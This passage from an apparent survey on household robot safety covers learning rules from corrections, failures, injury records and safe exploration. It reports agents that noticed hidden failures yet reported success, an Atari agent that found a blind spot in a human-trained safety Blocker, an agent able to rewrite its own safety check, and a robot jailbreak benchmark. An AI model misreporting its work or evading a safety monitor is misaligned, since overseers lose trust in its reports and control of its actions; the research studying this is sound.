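On most trips it doesn't need to decide. When the detour costs 6, both explanations recommend taking it. The difference matters only when the detour becomes expensive. Suppose three pushes have put the probability of a hard rule at 59%, and the detour now costs 14. If the person has only a penalty of 4, going round wastes 6 points. If the laptop really is off limits, suppose that crossing it does 1,000 points of harm on average. Asking takes 5 points' worth of the owner's attention. The expected losses are:

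| Policy | One trip | Ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the push as a rule | 2.4 | 24 |
| Ask once and follow the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Treat the push as a penalty | about 590 | about 5,900 |

A robot that considers both safety and preference as explanations for the push would go around the chair if it were making only one trip. If the chair were going to stay there, the robot would ask the person why they pushed it. It would rarely risk assuming that the push was only a preference.

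The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the figure of 1,000. Any finite figure also turns the rule back into a penalty. With these numbers, the robot would cross the laptop once the detour took about 24 minutes longer than the short route. That may be sensible for a laptop but unacceptable for a rule about scalding a child, so the robot should treat a correction that involves a possible injury as a hard rule until a person says otherwise. Treating every push that way would be too restrictive, because a home would slowly fill with forbidden areas. In the rug test, a single forbidden area kept the safety filter active for 62% of the run.

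Pushes that none of the robot's known features explain need the most care. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person might stop and ask about such a push, but that an assistive robot working close to someone could discard it and carry on. Discarding the push is fine if it expressed only a preference. But a robot working that close to someone is also the most likely to burn or hit them, so it should at least give way and keep clear of the place where the push happened until it can ask.

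A robot can usually wait to ask about a known rule until the rule first interferes with a task. If that task is carrying hot coffee, the robot should ask before it picks up the mug, so that it isn't holding the coffee while it waits for an answer.

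## Turning a robot's own failures into new rules

A person can correct a robot only if they see the danger in time. When nobody does, the robot hits or spills something, and the best it can do afterwards is avoid repeating the mistake. That takes five steps:

1. Detect that something went wrong.
2. Reconstruct what happened.
3. Name the cause.
4. Write a rule that would have prevented it.
5. Test the rule before it binds the robot.

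*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled, two-armed robot that went through most of these steps. While tidying a corner of a lab, it turned on the spot and the rear of its base swung into a cabinet. From then on, its programs checked the area the base would sweep in every movement.

### Why the turn hit the cabinet

A planning program can easily miss this kind of collision if it checks only the start and end of a turn. Suppose the robot's base extends 40 centimetres behind the point it turns about and 30 centimetres to each side, so its rear corners are 50 centimetres from that point. A cabinet stands 45 centimetres to the right of the turning point, and the robot makes a quarter turn to the left. The gap between the base and the cabinet is 15 centimetres before the turn and 5 centimetres after it, when the rear faces the cabinet.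 But 53 degrees into the turn, a rear corner points straight at the cabinet and would hit it, because the corner reaches 5 centimetres further than the space allows.

As a formula, the swept-area rule for a turn is

$$\Big(\bigcup_{0\le\theta\le\varphi}R_\theta B\Big)\cap O=\varnothing$$

Here *B* is the floor area under the base, *R*<sub>θ</sub>*B* is the same area after a turn of θ, and φ is the full angle of the turn. *O* is the floor that furniture and people occupy. The expression in brackets is all the floor the base covers during the turn, and it must not overlap *O*.

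### What the exploration study did

A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs its own programs, controlled the robot. On real robots it received instructions in plain language and no demonstrations. Nobody retrained the model; it kept what it learned in files containing programs, a library of skills, and notes on failed approaches. A skill entered the library only after its program had completed the task unattended.

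On eleven simulated tasks with dexterous hands, the average success rate rose from 32% after two practice runs to 97% after 32 runs. The tidying job had six parts, including parking an office chair and lifting a basket onto a cabinet. The robot completed all six in each of three trials, judging its own success from camera images. The collision with the cabinet happened in the first trial. The robot's built-in checks covered only its own joints, loads and self-collisions, and its preview tool simulated the robot without the room, so neither would have detected the collision.

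The agent kept other rules from its mistakes:

| Incident | Rule kept |
|---|---|
| Lifting a bucket from a squat overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot | Stand up before lifting |
| An unusual posture drove an arm's elbow into a camera | Use natural postures and keep the arm clear of the cameras |
| A simulated humanoid fell while crossing a bar | Cross only from foot placements that its falls had shown to be safe |

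These are anecdotes, and Huang and colleagues did not compare collision rates with and without the rules. People also helped the agent. The rule about standing up came from the operator's correction, and an operator watched the tidying throughout and gave advice, so the cabinet incident doesn't show that the agent could have managed all five steps alone. The best evidence that a lesson carried over is for the camera rule. When someone later put a banana in front of the camera that the arm had hit, the agent refused to pick up the banana and asked the operator to move it, because its forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera.

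### Detecting and reconstructing the failure

A robot can miss its own failures. In the same study, an agent wiping up soy sauce declared the table clean while thin streaks remained. The operator asked for a second wipe, and the agent then added a closer check with its wrist camera. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a card too thin to grasp from above. When a failure was hard to see, the agents often noticed something odd, explained it away and reported success.

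Once a robot knows that it has failed, it has to find the relevant moment in a long recording. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built an early system for this. It condenses the recording into three levels of text:

- The lowest level describes the objects in each camera frame, their states and positions, and any recognisable sounds.
- The middle level keeps only the frames where something changed.
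- The top level describes the scene at the end of each subgoal, such as "put the pot on the burner".

REFLECT then uses GPT-4 to check whether the robot met each subgoal. If the robot missed any, the system retrieves the events leading up to the first missed subgoal and uses GPT-4 to identify the cause. In one example, the robot reached the stove with nothing in its gripper, and the system identified the cause from a sound eight seconds earlier, when the pot had dropped. If the robot met every subgoal but the task still failed, the system uses GPT-4 to look for a mistake in the plan.

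In simulation, where object recognition was perfect, human graders accepted 88% of the system's explanations for failures in carrying out a plan (execution failures) and 84% for mistakes in the plan itself. On 30 real failures, the figures were 69% and 79%. Without sound, the figure for real execution failures fell to 50%. In simulation, the robot recovered from 79% of execution failures with an explanation and 42% without one.

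REFLECT is less suited to safety because it starts from a failed task. In the tidying trial, the base pushed the cabinet. If a robot does that but still ends up facing the right way, it has met its subgoal, and nothing triggers REFLECT to examine the recording of the bump. A robot that learns safety rules needs a separate signal for harm, such as an unexpected force on the base or a cabinet that has moved.

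### Naming the cause

REFLECT relied on a general language model to name causes. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a model for the job. Real failures with known causes are scarce, so they took successful simulated runs and spoiled them in one of seven ways:

- The gripper doesn't close.
- The grip loosens on the way.
- The hand goes to the wrong position.
- The hand turns to the wrong angle.
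- The hand doesn't turn at all.
- The robot does the steps in the wrong order.
- The robot picks the wrong object.

Because the program knew what it had changed, it could label each cause correctly. This produced 49,000 examples from 79 tasks.

AHA correctly classified 70% of steps in new simulated tasks as successes or failures, compared with 61% for GPT-4o with five worked examples. On real failures from the REFLECT dataset, AHA scored 64% and GPT-4o 57%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures it was trained on. None of the seven types of failure in its training data covers a robot's base hitting furniture behind it.

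Both systems are now mostly of historical interest. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a study of failures in two-handed tool use, cites several specialised successors, including RoboFAC and I-FailSense. More significantly, general-purpose agents now watch the robot, explain a failure and try again within one session, without a separate explanation system.

The best of these agents are much better at acting on a cause than at finding it. In the *LEAF* tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of tasks on the first attempt and 87% within three attempts. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 the hidden cause, most of the agent's remaining errors disappeared. Weaker agents struggled both to find the cause and to carry out the task.

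Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, measured explanations in situations where safety was at stake. They showed models a series of frames from a robot's task, and each model had to choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover alone or call a person. In 99 cases the right response was to recover. When a model chose that, another AI model checked whether it had identified the right failure mechanism and proposed a workable next step:

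| Model | Chose to recover | Wrong mechanism, among those | Fully correct, of all 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 | 10.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51 | 17.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80 | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80 | 62.5% | 22.2% |

The last two models are open-weight and could run on a household's own hardware more easily than the others. They got the mechanism wrong in about half of the cases where they correctly chose to recover. Qwen also chose to recover in 85% of the cases it should have handed to a person.

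The stronger models' measured error rates are probably somewhat too low, because these models chose to recover in only 36 to 56 of the 99 cases, which may have been the easier ones. Still, with error rates of 9% to 18%, the three best models are accurate enough for a robot to propose rules, provided the rules are checked before it adopts them. The test also used generated video, without force or sound data. A real robot would have more evidence, but from messier scenes.

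### How a rule goes wrong

The cabinet collision has several possible causes. The plan may not have accounted for the rear of the base, the wheels may have slipped, or somebody may have moved the cabinet after the robot mapped the room. If the robot attributes the collision to its speed, it will write a rule to turn more slowly and will still hit the cabinet. The recordings can often identify the cause. If the base followed its commands exactly and the cabinet was where the map showed it, the plan caused the collision.

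Some failures don't call for a rule. Xie and colleagues distinguish *slips*, such as a missed grasp that succeeds on the next try, from *traps*, where the same plan will fail again. A rule written after a slip restricts the robot without preventing future failures.

A rule based on the right cause can still be too narrow or too broad. "Do not turn beside this cabinet" would have prevented the collision, but it doesn't protect another cabinet, a chair or a dog. "Never turn" protects all of these but makes the robot useless, because its wheels cannot move it sideways. "Keep 50 centimetres clear all round before turning" is less extreme but still too broad. With the cabinet 45 centimetres away, it forbids a 10-degree turn, even though the robot's rear corner would stay at least about 8 centimetres from the cabinet. The swept-area check allows that turn but forbids the quarter turn.

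When a rule is too narrow, the robot eventually hits something else, which exposes the gap. An overly broad rule is harder to detect because it keeps the robot from collecting evidence against it. If a rule forbids all turns, for example, the robot has no turning accidents and never observes that some turns are safe.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the bucket is under a low shelf. The wrist rule requires the robot to stand up before lifting, but a clearance rule forbids standing up there. If both are hard constraints, the robot cannot lift the bucket without breaking one. It can leave the bucket and ask for help, but it may not have that option if it is already holding something hot. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which rule the robot may break, and preventing a burn should take priority over preventing a dent in the shelf.

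A correct rule can also fail if the robot can't apply it. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) report in *Butter-Bench* that language models drove a wheeled robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. After that the models avoided stairs, but they often couldn't tell stairs from ramps. One model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people, but it steered badly and drove the robot off the edge.

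### Testing a rule before it binds

The robot, or its designers, can run three checks on a new rule. They can replay the failure in simulation with the rule in force, run past successes against the rule, and ask a person to approve it. The first two catch different mistakes, as the cabinet case shows:

| Proposed rule | Replay of the collision | Past safe turns in open space | New test with a chair in the cabinet's place |
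|---|---|---|---|
| Turn more slowly | Still hits | Allowed | Still hits |
| Do not turn beside this cabinet | Prevented | Allowed | Still hits |
| Never turn | Prevented | Blocked | Prevented |
| Check the swept area | Prevented | Allowed | Prevented |

Replaying the failure with the new rule in place shows whether the rule addresses the right cause, and checking the rule against past successes shows whether it is too broad. A rule that is too narrow passes both tests, so the replay also has to include variations on the original scene.

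Checking a new rule against old recordings takes little computation, because the computer only has to test whether the rule would have blocked each action in a successful run. But recordings don't include the outcomes of other actions, so testing what the robot would do instead requires a simulator or a real trial. The recorded actions must also have been safe, because a good rule should block a turn that missed a chair by a centimetre only through luck.

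Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tried the most systematic version of such testing. Their agent controlled a simulated arm. After each round of practice, a language model read the failures and proposed a new set of rules and facts, which had to pass two checks:

- An automatic gate rejected any rule that contained a number, a colour, or the name of an object or task. Facts could contain numbers, but each number had to appear in a measurement that the robot had made.
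- The agent then attempted a set of tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new one. The new text took effect only if the agent completed at least three more attempts and was no less safe. Any contact between the arm and the table counted as unsafe.

The gate would reject "do not turn beside this cabinet" because it names an object. "Never turn" would pass, but the agent would then fail tasks and the rule would be dropped. The gate would also reject useful rules such as "do not carry coffee over laptops", so a household version would have to allow rules that name kinds of objects but reject those that name individual ones.

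The rule sets that were kept helped the agent complete 18 to 42 more of 99 new attempts, but they did not make it safer. All seven contacts with the table in those attempts happened under improved rule sets, and all involved the same part of a finger, which hung 12 millimetres below the fingertip position reported by the robot's tools. The agent had no way to measure this gap, so it couldn't have written the right rule. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm has to enforce the clearance above the table.

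The result also shows that a short test reveals little about rare accidents. If a rule still lets the base hit something once in 50 turns, a test of 20 turns will finish without a collision about two times in three. A robot can run thousands of turns in simulation, but only against hazards that the simulator includes.

Huang and colleagues used partial versions of these checks. When the agent extended a program for finding a hidden cube, it tested the new code on current and past sensor recordings. After a program for loading an air fryer had worked unattended, the agent asked the operator to move and rotate the fryer. The program succeeded in all but one of the new positions, and the failure exposed two errors, which the agent fixed. These tests checked whether the programs worked, and none of the studies here reports replaying an accident with the new safety rule in place. The damage-tracking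 simulator that Balaji and colleagues built would suit such a test.

People can approve a rule more easily when they can read it. The system in *Teach and Grow* (2026) stores an explanation of each failure in an editable memory, so an operator can correct a rule that is too general or forbid a particular way of recovering. *RobotUse* (2026) keeps its lessons in a written playbook. One lesson, added after the robot left cubes on a stack it was supposed to clear, is to look at the stack again before declaring the job finished. Anyone can judge a rule like that, and most people would reject "never turn". But a reader would not spot a missing 12 millimetres, and neither study measures how many bad rules people catch. Showing reviewers which past actions a rule would have blocked would help. Reviewers will also see few accidents from any one robot, which is a reason to collect incidents from many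 sites.

Finally, a tested rule constrains the robot only if the robot can't remove it. In the exploration study, a separate software layer blocks commands that exceed its limits, and the agent can't edit that layer. But the swept-area check is in the agent's own programs, which the agent can rewrite. To make the check a full safety constraint, an engineer would have to move it into the protected layer, where it would also block unsafe turns from later programs that omit the check.

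## Learning rules from incident and injury records

A single household robot might run for years without seriously hurting anyone, and nobody would stage a scalding or a poisoning to teach it what to avoid, but hospitals treat such injuries every day. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, with falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning as the leading causes.

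Records of these accidents cover hazards that an owner would never demonstrate and might not be in the room to correct. One of the reports that Jindal and colleagues used concerns a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot that tidies bedside tables needs a rule about children getting hold of pills.

### From hospital reports to a robot constitution

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to turn such reports into rules on a large scale. Their work at Google DeepMind produced a benchmark called ASIMOV and a method for writing *robot constitutions*. A constitution here is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model consults when it decides whether an instruction is acceptable. The process has five steps:

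1. Collect injury reports from hospitals and images of real scenes.
2. Use text and image generators to turn these into undesirable situations, with instructions that a robot might receive in them. This produced about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.
3. Generate rules from this material, and combine them into constitutions of different lengths.
4. Amend the rules automatically to make them more nuanced.
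5. Give a model a constitution, ask it which instructions are acceptable, and compare its answers with people's.

The amending step matters because a rule written straight from an accident is usually too broad. Suppose a report describes a toddler who was burned by spilling a cup of coffee that an adult had handed over. "Never hand anyone a hot drink" would have prevented the burn, but it would also stop the robot from serving coffee. An amended rule might forbid this only for children and people who can't hold a cup steadily. That rule is better, but the report doesn't describe any adults who took hot cups safely, so the exception for them comes from the model's general knowledge.

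With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. The rate was lower with human-written constitutions and with no constitution. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people about one time in six, and a single agreement rate doesn't distinguish approving dangerous requests from refusing harmless ones.

A constitution also falls short of a safety constraint because it is only text, and tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that good judgement in text can carry over poorly to controlling a robot.

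### Injury reports as test cases

ASIMOV-2.0, the follow-up by Jindal and colleagues, is much smaller and uses injury reports mainly to test models. The reports come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which samples about 100 American hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments. It records around 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short description, a diagnostic code and some facts about the patient.

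A generator model reads a report and writes a brief scenario and an action a robot might take. A critic model checks that the scenario stays close to the report and that the action isn't trivially safe or unsafe. The generator revises both until the critic's score is high enough. Five people then judge which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action changes the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. In the pill case, the action is to tell the grandmother immediately.

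Across 319 scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk. The top models scored 74% on this task, compared with 38% for always answering "no change". Judging actions is the more important skill for a robot, since it has to choose what to do about a hazard.

Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much. This is reasonable because a benchmark needs agreed answers, but it probably removes many of the cases nearest the boundary between safe and unsafe. A model could judge every remaining scenario correctly and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

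They also generated short videos from injury reports and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A mug falls from a 90-centimetre counter in about 0.43 seconds, so an error of that size can easily make the robot miss its only chance to act.

Limits that depend on the robot's body, such as how much it can lift, came from industrial safety standards instead of injury reports. The models were given 164 generated images and had to point only at objects that the robot could handle within a stated limit. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

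### Scores in 2026

Newer models do far better on tests of this last kind. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists results that DeepMind published in July 2026 for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks. One test measures whether a model keeps to physical safety instructions, and the other whether it detects people nearby:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
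|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 had come out only in April, so a single software update could take a household robot from following fewer than half of its safety instructions to following nearly all of them. An update could presumably also make a robot less safe. Hansen and Xu (2026) also report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

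On tasks modelled on injury reports, the Gemini Robotics-ER models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% with text and 10% with video, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. Neither test measures how well a model learns from such reports.

DeepMind has since added ASIMOV-Agentic and ASIMOV-Jailbreak to the ASIMOV family. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, covers attempts to trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 99.5% resistance rate for Gemini 4 Argon.

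Despite the high scores, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including those where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. These uses arguably include carrying hot coffee past a child.

### The missing denominator

An injury log can show that an accident is possible, but not how likely it is. To estimate the risk, a designer also needs to know how often people did the same thing safely:

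$$\text{risk per occasion}=\frac{\text{accidents}}{\text{accidents}+\text{safe occasions}}$$

Suppose a log contains 20 burns from carrying mugs and 5 from draining pasta. With the log alone, carrying mugs looks four times as dangerous. Now suppose someone had counted every occasion:

| Activity | Burns in the log | Total occasions | Burns per million occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a mug | 20 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
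| Draining pasta | 5 | 50,000 | 100 |

Draining pasta once is five times as dangerous as carrying coffee once, but a robot that took its priorities from the log would be more careful with the coffee. The hospital sample doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect estimate of how many Americans burn themselves with coffee wouldn't include how often they carry it.

A model that learns from injury reports can also miss rare, severe injuries because minor ones are much more common. If 10 of 10,000 reports describe a life-threatening injury and a model writes rules from 100 reports picked at random, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the ten. Jindal and colleagues reduce this problem by rebalancing their reports across types of injury. In their final set, 139 of the 319 scenarios involve a risk of severe injury, and only 38 involve a risk of minor injury or none.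 Rebalancing is a good way to choose test cases, but the share of burns in the benchmark, for example, can't be used to estimate how common burns are.

Hospital logs also omit burns that people treat at home, and they omit near misses, such as when a parent catches a mug as it slides off the table. A record of that near miss would be especially useful because it would contain both the hazard and the action that prevented the injury.

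### Records of robots

Surgical robots have one of the longest public records of robot-related harm. American manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries in which a medical device may have played a part, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports, which combine coded fields with a written account. In a 2016 study, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 10,624 events in 14 years of reports on robotic surgery, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some of the malfunctions, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, or the robot moved unintentionally.

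The malfunction reports are valuable because they include many faults that injured nobody, which hospital logs leave out. The number of operations is also roughly known, so Alemzadeh and colleagues could estimate a rate of about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. The true figure could be quite different, since some events go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm. The FDA warns against using the reports alone to calculate rates. Because the reports cover robots steered by surgeons, they are also of limited use for household robots, which have to make their own decisions.

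General AI incident databases cover more kinds of machine in less detail. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories that people submit. It includes a 2022 incident in which a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old's finger at a Moscow tournament. Officials said the boy had made his move before the robot finished its turn. A designer could reasonably propose from this that the arm should stop whenever a hand reaches over the board. But news stories rarely include the grip force or the arm's speed, so designers usually can't use them to set a grip force limit that would prevent such an injury.

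RoboColosseum, a project announced in 2026 with the AI platform Hugging Face, could provide the missing denominator for robot failure rates. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that it will offer access to more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments, with 10,000 hours of evaluation. The partners plan to publish every run, including failures. O'Shei expects the failures to supply the negative examples robots need in order to learn to recover. The successful runs matter just as much for safety, because they make it possible to calculate how often a given action goes wrong.

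For grave accidents, though, 10,000 hours is a small sample. If no one suffered a serious injury in that time, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 3 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, a household that used its robot for two hours a day would have a serious injury about every four and a half years, and a million such households would have about 219,000 a year. The real rate would probably be far lower, but the runs wouldn't be enough to show that. The calculation also assumes that test sites resemble homes, and few test sites will have toddlers in them.

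Someone also has to label the harm in these recordings, because a run that completes its task can still have done damage.

### Human accidents and robot accidents

Because records of robot incidents are so sparse, most of the evidence about severe harm at home will keep coming from accidents that didn't involve robots. Jindal and colleagues see this as an advantage, since waiting for robots to injure people would be slow and would mean a great many people getting hurt. How well the evidence applies to robots depends on what caused the accident.

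Some hazards are the same whoever creates them. A pill within a toddler's reach is dangerous whether a grandmother or a robot left it there. Reports of poisonings, scalds and choking can therefore support rules about where a robot puts things and whom it hands them to.

Reports are much less useful when the accident depended on a human body or human attention. People burn themselves because they are tired, or trip because they are looking at a phone. A robot may fail to see a glass door, keep squeezing because its palm has no touch sensors, or spill a drink during an emergency stop. A humanoid that loses power can fall on somebody. Hospital narratives about injuries in ordinary homes contain almost nothing about these failures, but that does not show they are rare.

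### From a report to a candidate rule

Suppose several reports describe toddlers pulling mugs of coffee off tables. A designer can draw a candidate rule from them, such as "do not leave a hot drink within a child's reach". The designer can also turn the reports into a test case by building the scene in a simulator, with a child-sized figure beside the table, and varying it by adding a tablecloth that the child could pull. Before requiring the robot to follow the rule, the designer should also check it against past safe runs, as with any rule learned from the robot's own failures.

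A designer can't determine from the reports how far from the edge the mug has to be. Most narratives omit the distance, and any distance a generator adds is invented. Even if three reports gave distances of 5, 10 and 20 centimetres, a margin of either 25 or 60 centimetres would have put the mug beyond all three. An absence of reports at 40 centimetres might mean that toddlers can't reach that far, or that few people put their mugs there. To choose between the margins, the designer needs to know how often a mug stood at 40 centimetres with a toddler nearby and nothing happened. Measuring toddlers' reach would be quicker and more reliable than collecting another thousand injury reports.

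## Learning what is dangerous without causing harm

A robot could experiment to find some of the limits that injury reports don't give. For instance, it could learn how fast it can carry a full mug of coffee by speeding up a little on each trip until the coffee spilled. Trips just below and just above the limit would show where the limit is, but every trip above it would spill coffee. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a failed attempt may also leave the robot in a state from which it can't continue its plan.

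Researchers have tried four ways to learn what is dangerous while avoiding most of the harm. The robot can explore outward from what it knows to be safe, a person can block its dangerous actions, people can judge simulated behaviour, or the robot can practise inside a learned model.

### Expanding outward from a safe start

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start the robot in a few states that are known to be safe. As it moves, it measures some quantity that shows how close danger is. If that quantity can't change faster than a known rate, a good reading in one state also certifies the states near it. A new state *s* is safe if, for at least one state *s*′ already in the safe set,

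$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

Here *l*(*s*′) is the lowest plausible value of the quantity at *s*′, *L* is the fastest rate at which it can change, *d* is the distance between the two states, and *h* is the lowest acceptable value.

For the mug, the quantity could be the smallest gap between the coffee and the rim during a trip. Suppose the gap must stay above 5 millimetres, the sensor may be off by 1 millimetre, and the gap shrinks by at most 1 millimetre for each extra centimetre per second. On a first trip at 10 centimetres per second, the robot measures a gap of 20 millimetres. The true gap is at least 19, which leaves 14 to spare, so every speed up to 24 is safe. The robot then tries 24, and continues in the same way:

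| Speed tried (cm/s) | Measured gap (mm) | Lowest possible gap (mm) | To spare (mm) | Certified up to (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 24 |
| 24 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 33 |
| 33 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 38 |
| 38 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 40 |
| 40 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 41 |

The steps get smaller near the limit, and the robot stops when the measured gap reaches 6 millimetres, without having spilled anything.

This depends on the assumed rate at which the gap shrinks as speed increases. Liquid sloshes much more when the motion matches its natural frequency. If the gap were 12 millimetres at 30 centimetres per second and shrank by 5 millimetres for each additional centimetre per second, the trip at 33 centimetres per second would spill coffee, even though it was safe according to the calculation.

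The algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues also requires that the robot can reach each new state by safe steps and get back. Among the states that meet these conditions and could enlarge the safe set, the robot visits the one whose reading is most uncertain. A Gaussian process provides the lower bounds and the uncertainty.

A simulated rover used the method to explore a real map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with slopes too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and made no unsafe moves. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe move, as did one that moved at random.

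Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads. The rover experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Its confidence intervals were narrower, it did not use the rate *L* to decide which states were safe, and the researchers had to tune the model's smoothness to make exploration both safe and useful. The rover's safe exploration is therefore evidence for the looser version, on one piece of terrain.

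The approach suits hazards that give some warning. A mug pushed towards the edge of a table stays steady until it tips, so a robot that measured wobble would get no warning. Measuring the distance from the mug's centre of mass to the edge would work, but an engineer has to choose that quantity before the robot starts exploring.

### A person who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

People can often see trouble coming without being able to say what they are measuring. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used this ability to supervise a learning agent in three Atari video games:

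1. A person watches the game in slow motion and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe.
2. The system substitutes a safe action and takes points off the agent.
3. A classifier called the Blocker trains on the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold to catch every catastrophe, at the cost of some needless blocks.
4. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

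In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. The Blocker needed about four hours of supervision, with 120 labelled catastrophes. The agent then mastered the game without ever entering the zone. The same Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the zone by agents with different designs, including one trained to seek it out. There were no catastrophes in Space Invaders either, where the agent must not shoot its own barriers. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

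Road Runner was harder. The agent had to avoid dying on the first level, but it could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect that the agent was about to die. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. At that rate, a robot issuing 20 commands a second would cause a catastrophe about every eight minutes.

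For comparison, the researchers trained agents that lost points for catastrophes but whose actions nobody blocked. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. This is good evidence for enforcing a constraint in a separate filter that the agent's further training can't change.

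The amount of human time needed is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where *t* is the time to check one action, ρ is the number of actions checked for each catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. The agent was reckless at first, so examples came quickly. If it had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 actions, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A household robot should be careful from its first day, so its owner would be in the second situation.

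The researchers also chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, and they slowed the games down, which isn't possible with physical events such as a mug falling. The person would also miss about three of 120 attempted catastrophes at the 2.8% miss rate that Wang and colleagues found with their more reliable arm.

Newer systems automate more of the supervision. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to step in on a real robot, what to do instead and when to give control back, while a person can still take over in an emergency. This reduces the person's workload, but the agent is still learning while it supervises the robot's practice, so the person is needed most at the start.

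### Asking about behaviour that never happened

People can also judge danger from a video, and nothing in the video has to have happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that works in this way:

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded runs, so that a computer can generate new ones.
2. Generate four kinds of run: those that the current reward model is least sure about, those it scores highest, those it scores lowest, and those least like the runs already labelled.
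3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on the labels and go back to step 2, until the person is satisfied.

The highest-scoring runs expose cases where the reward model has mistaken bad behaviour for good, and the lowest-scoring ones supply examples of danger. For each kind, the computer looks for the run τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

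where *J* measures how well the run fits the kind, *p* is its probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. A small λ allows questions about situations far from anything on record, but some of them may make no sense to the person.

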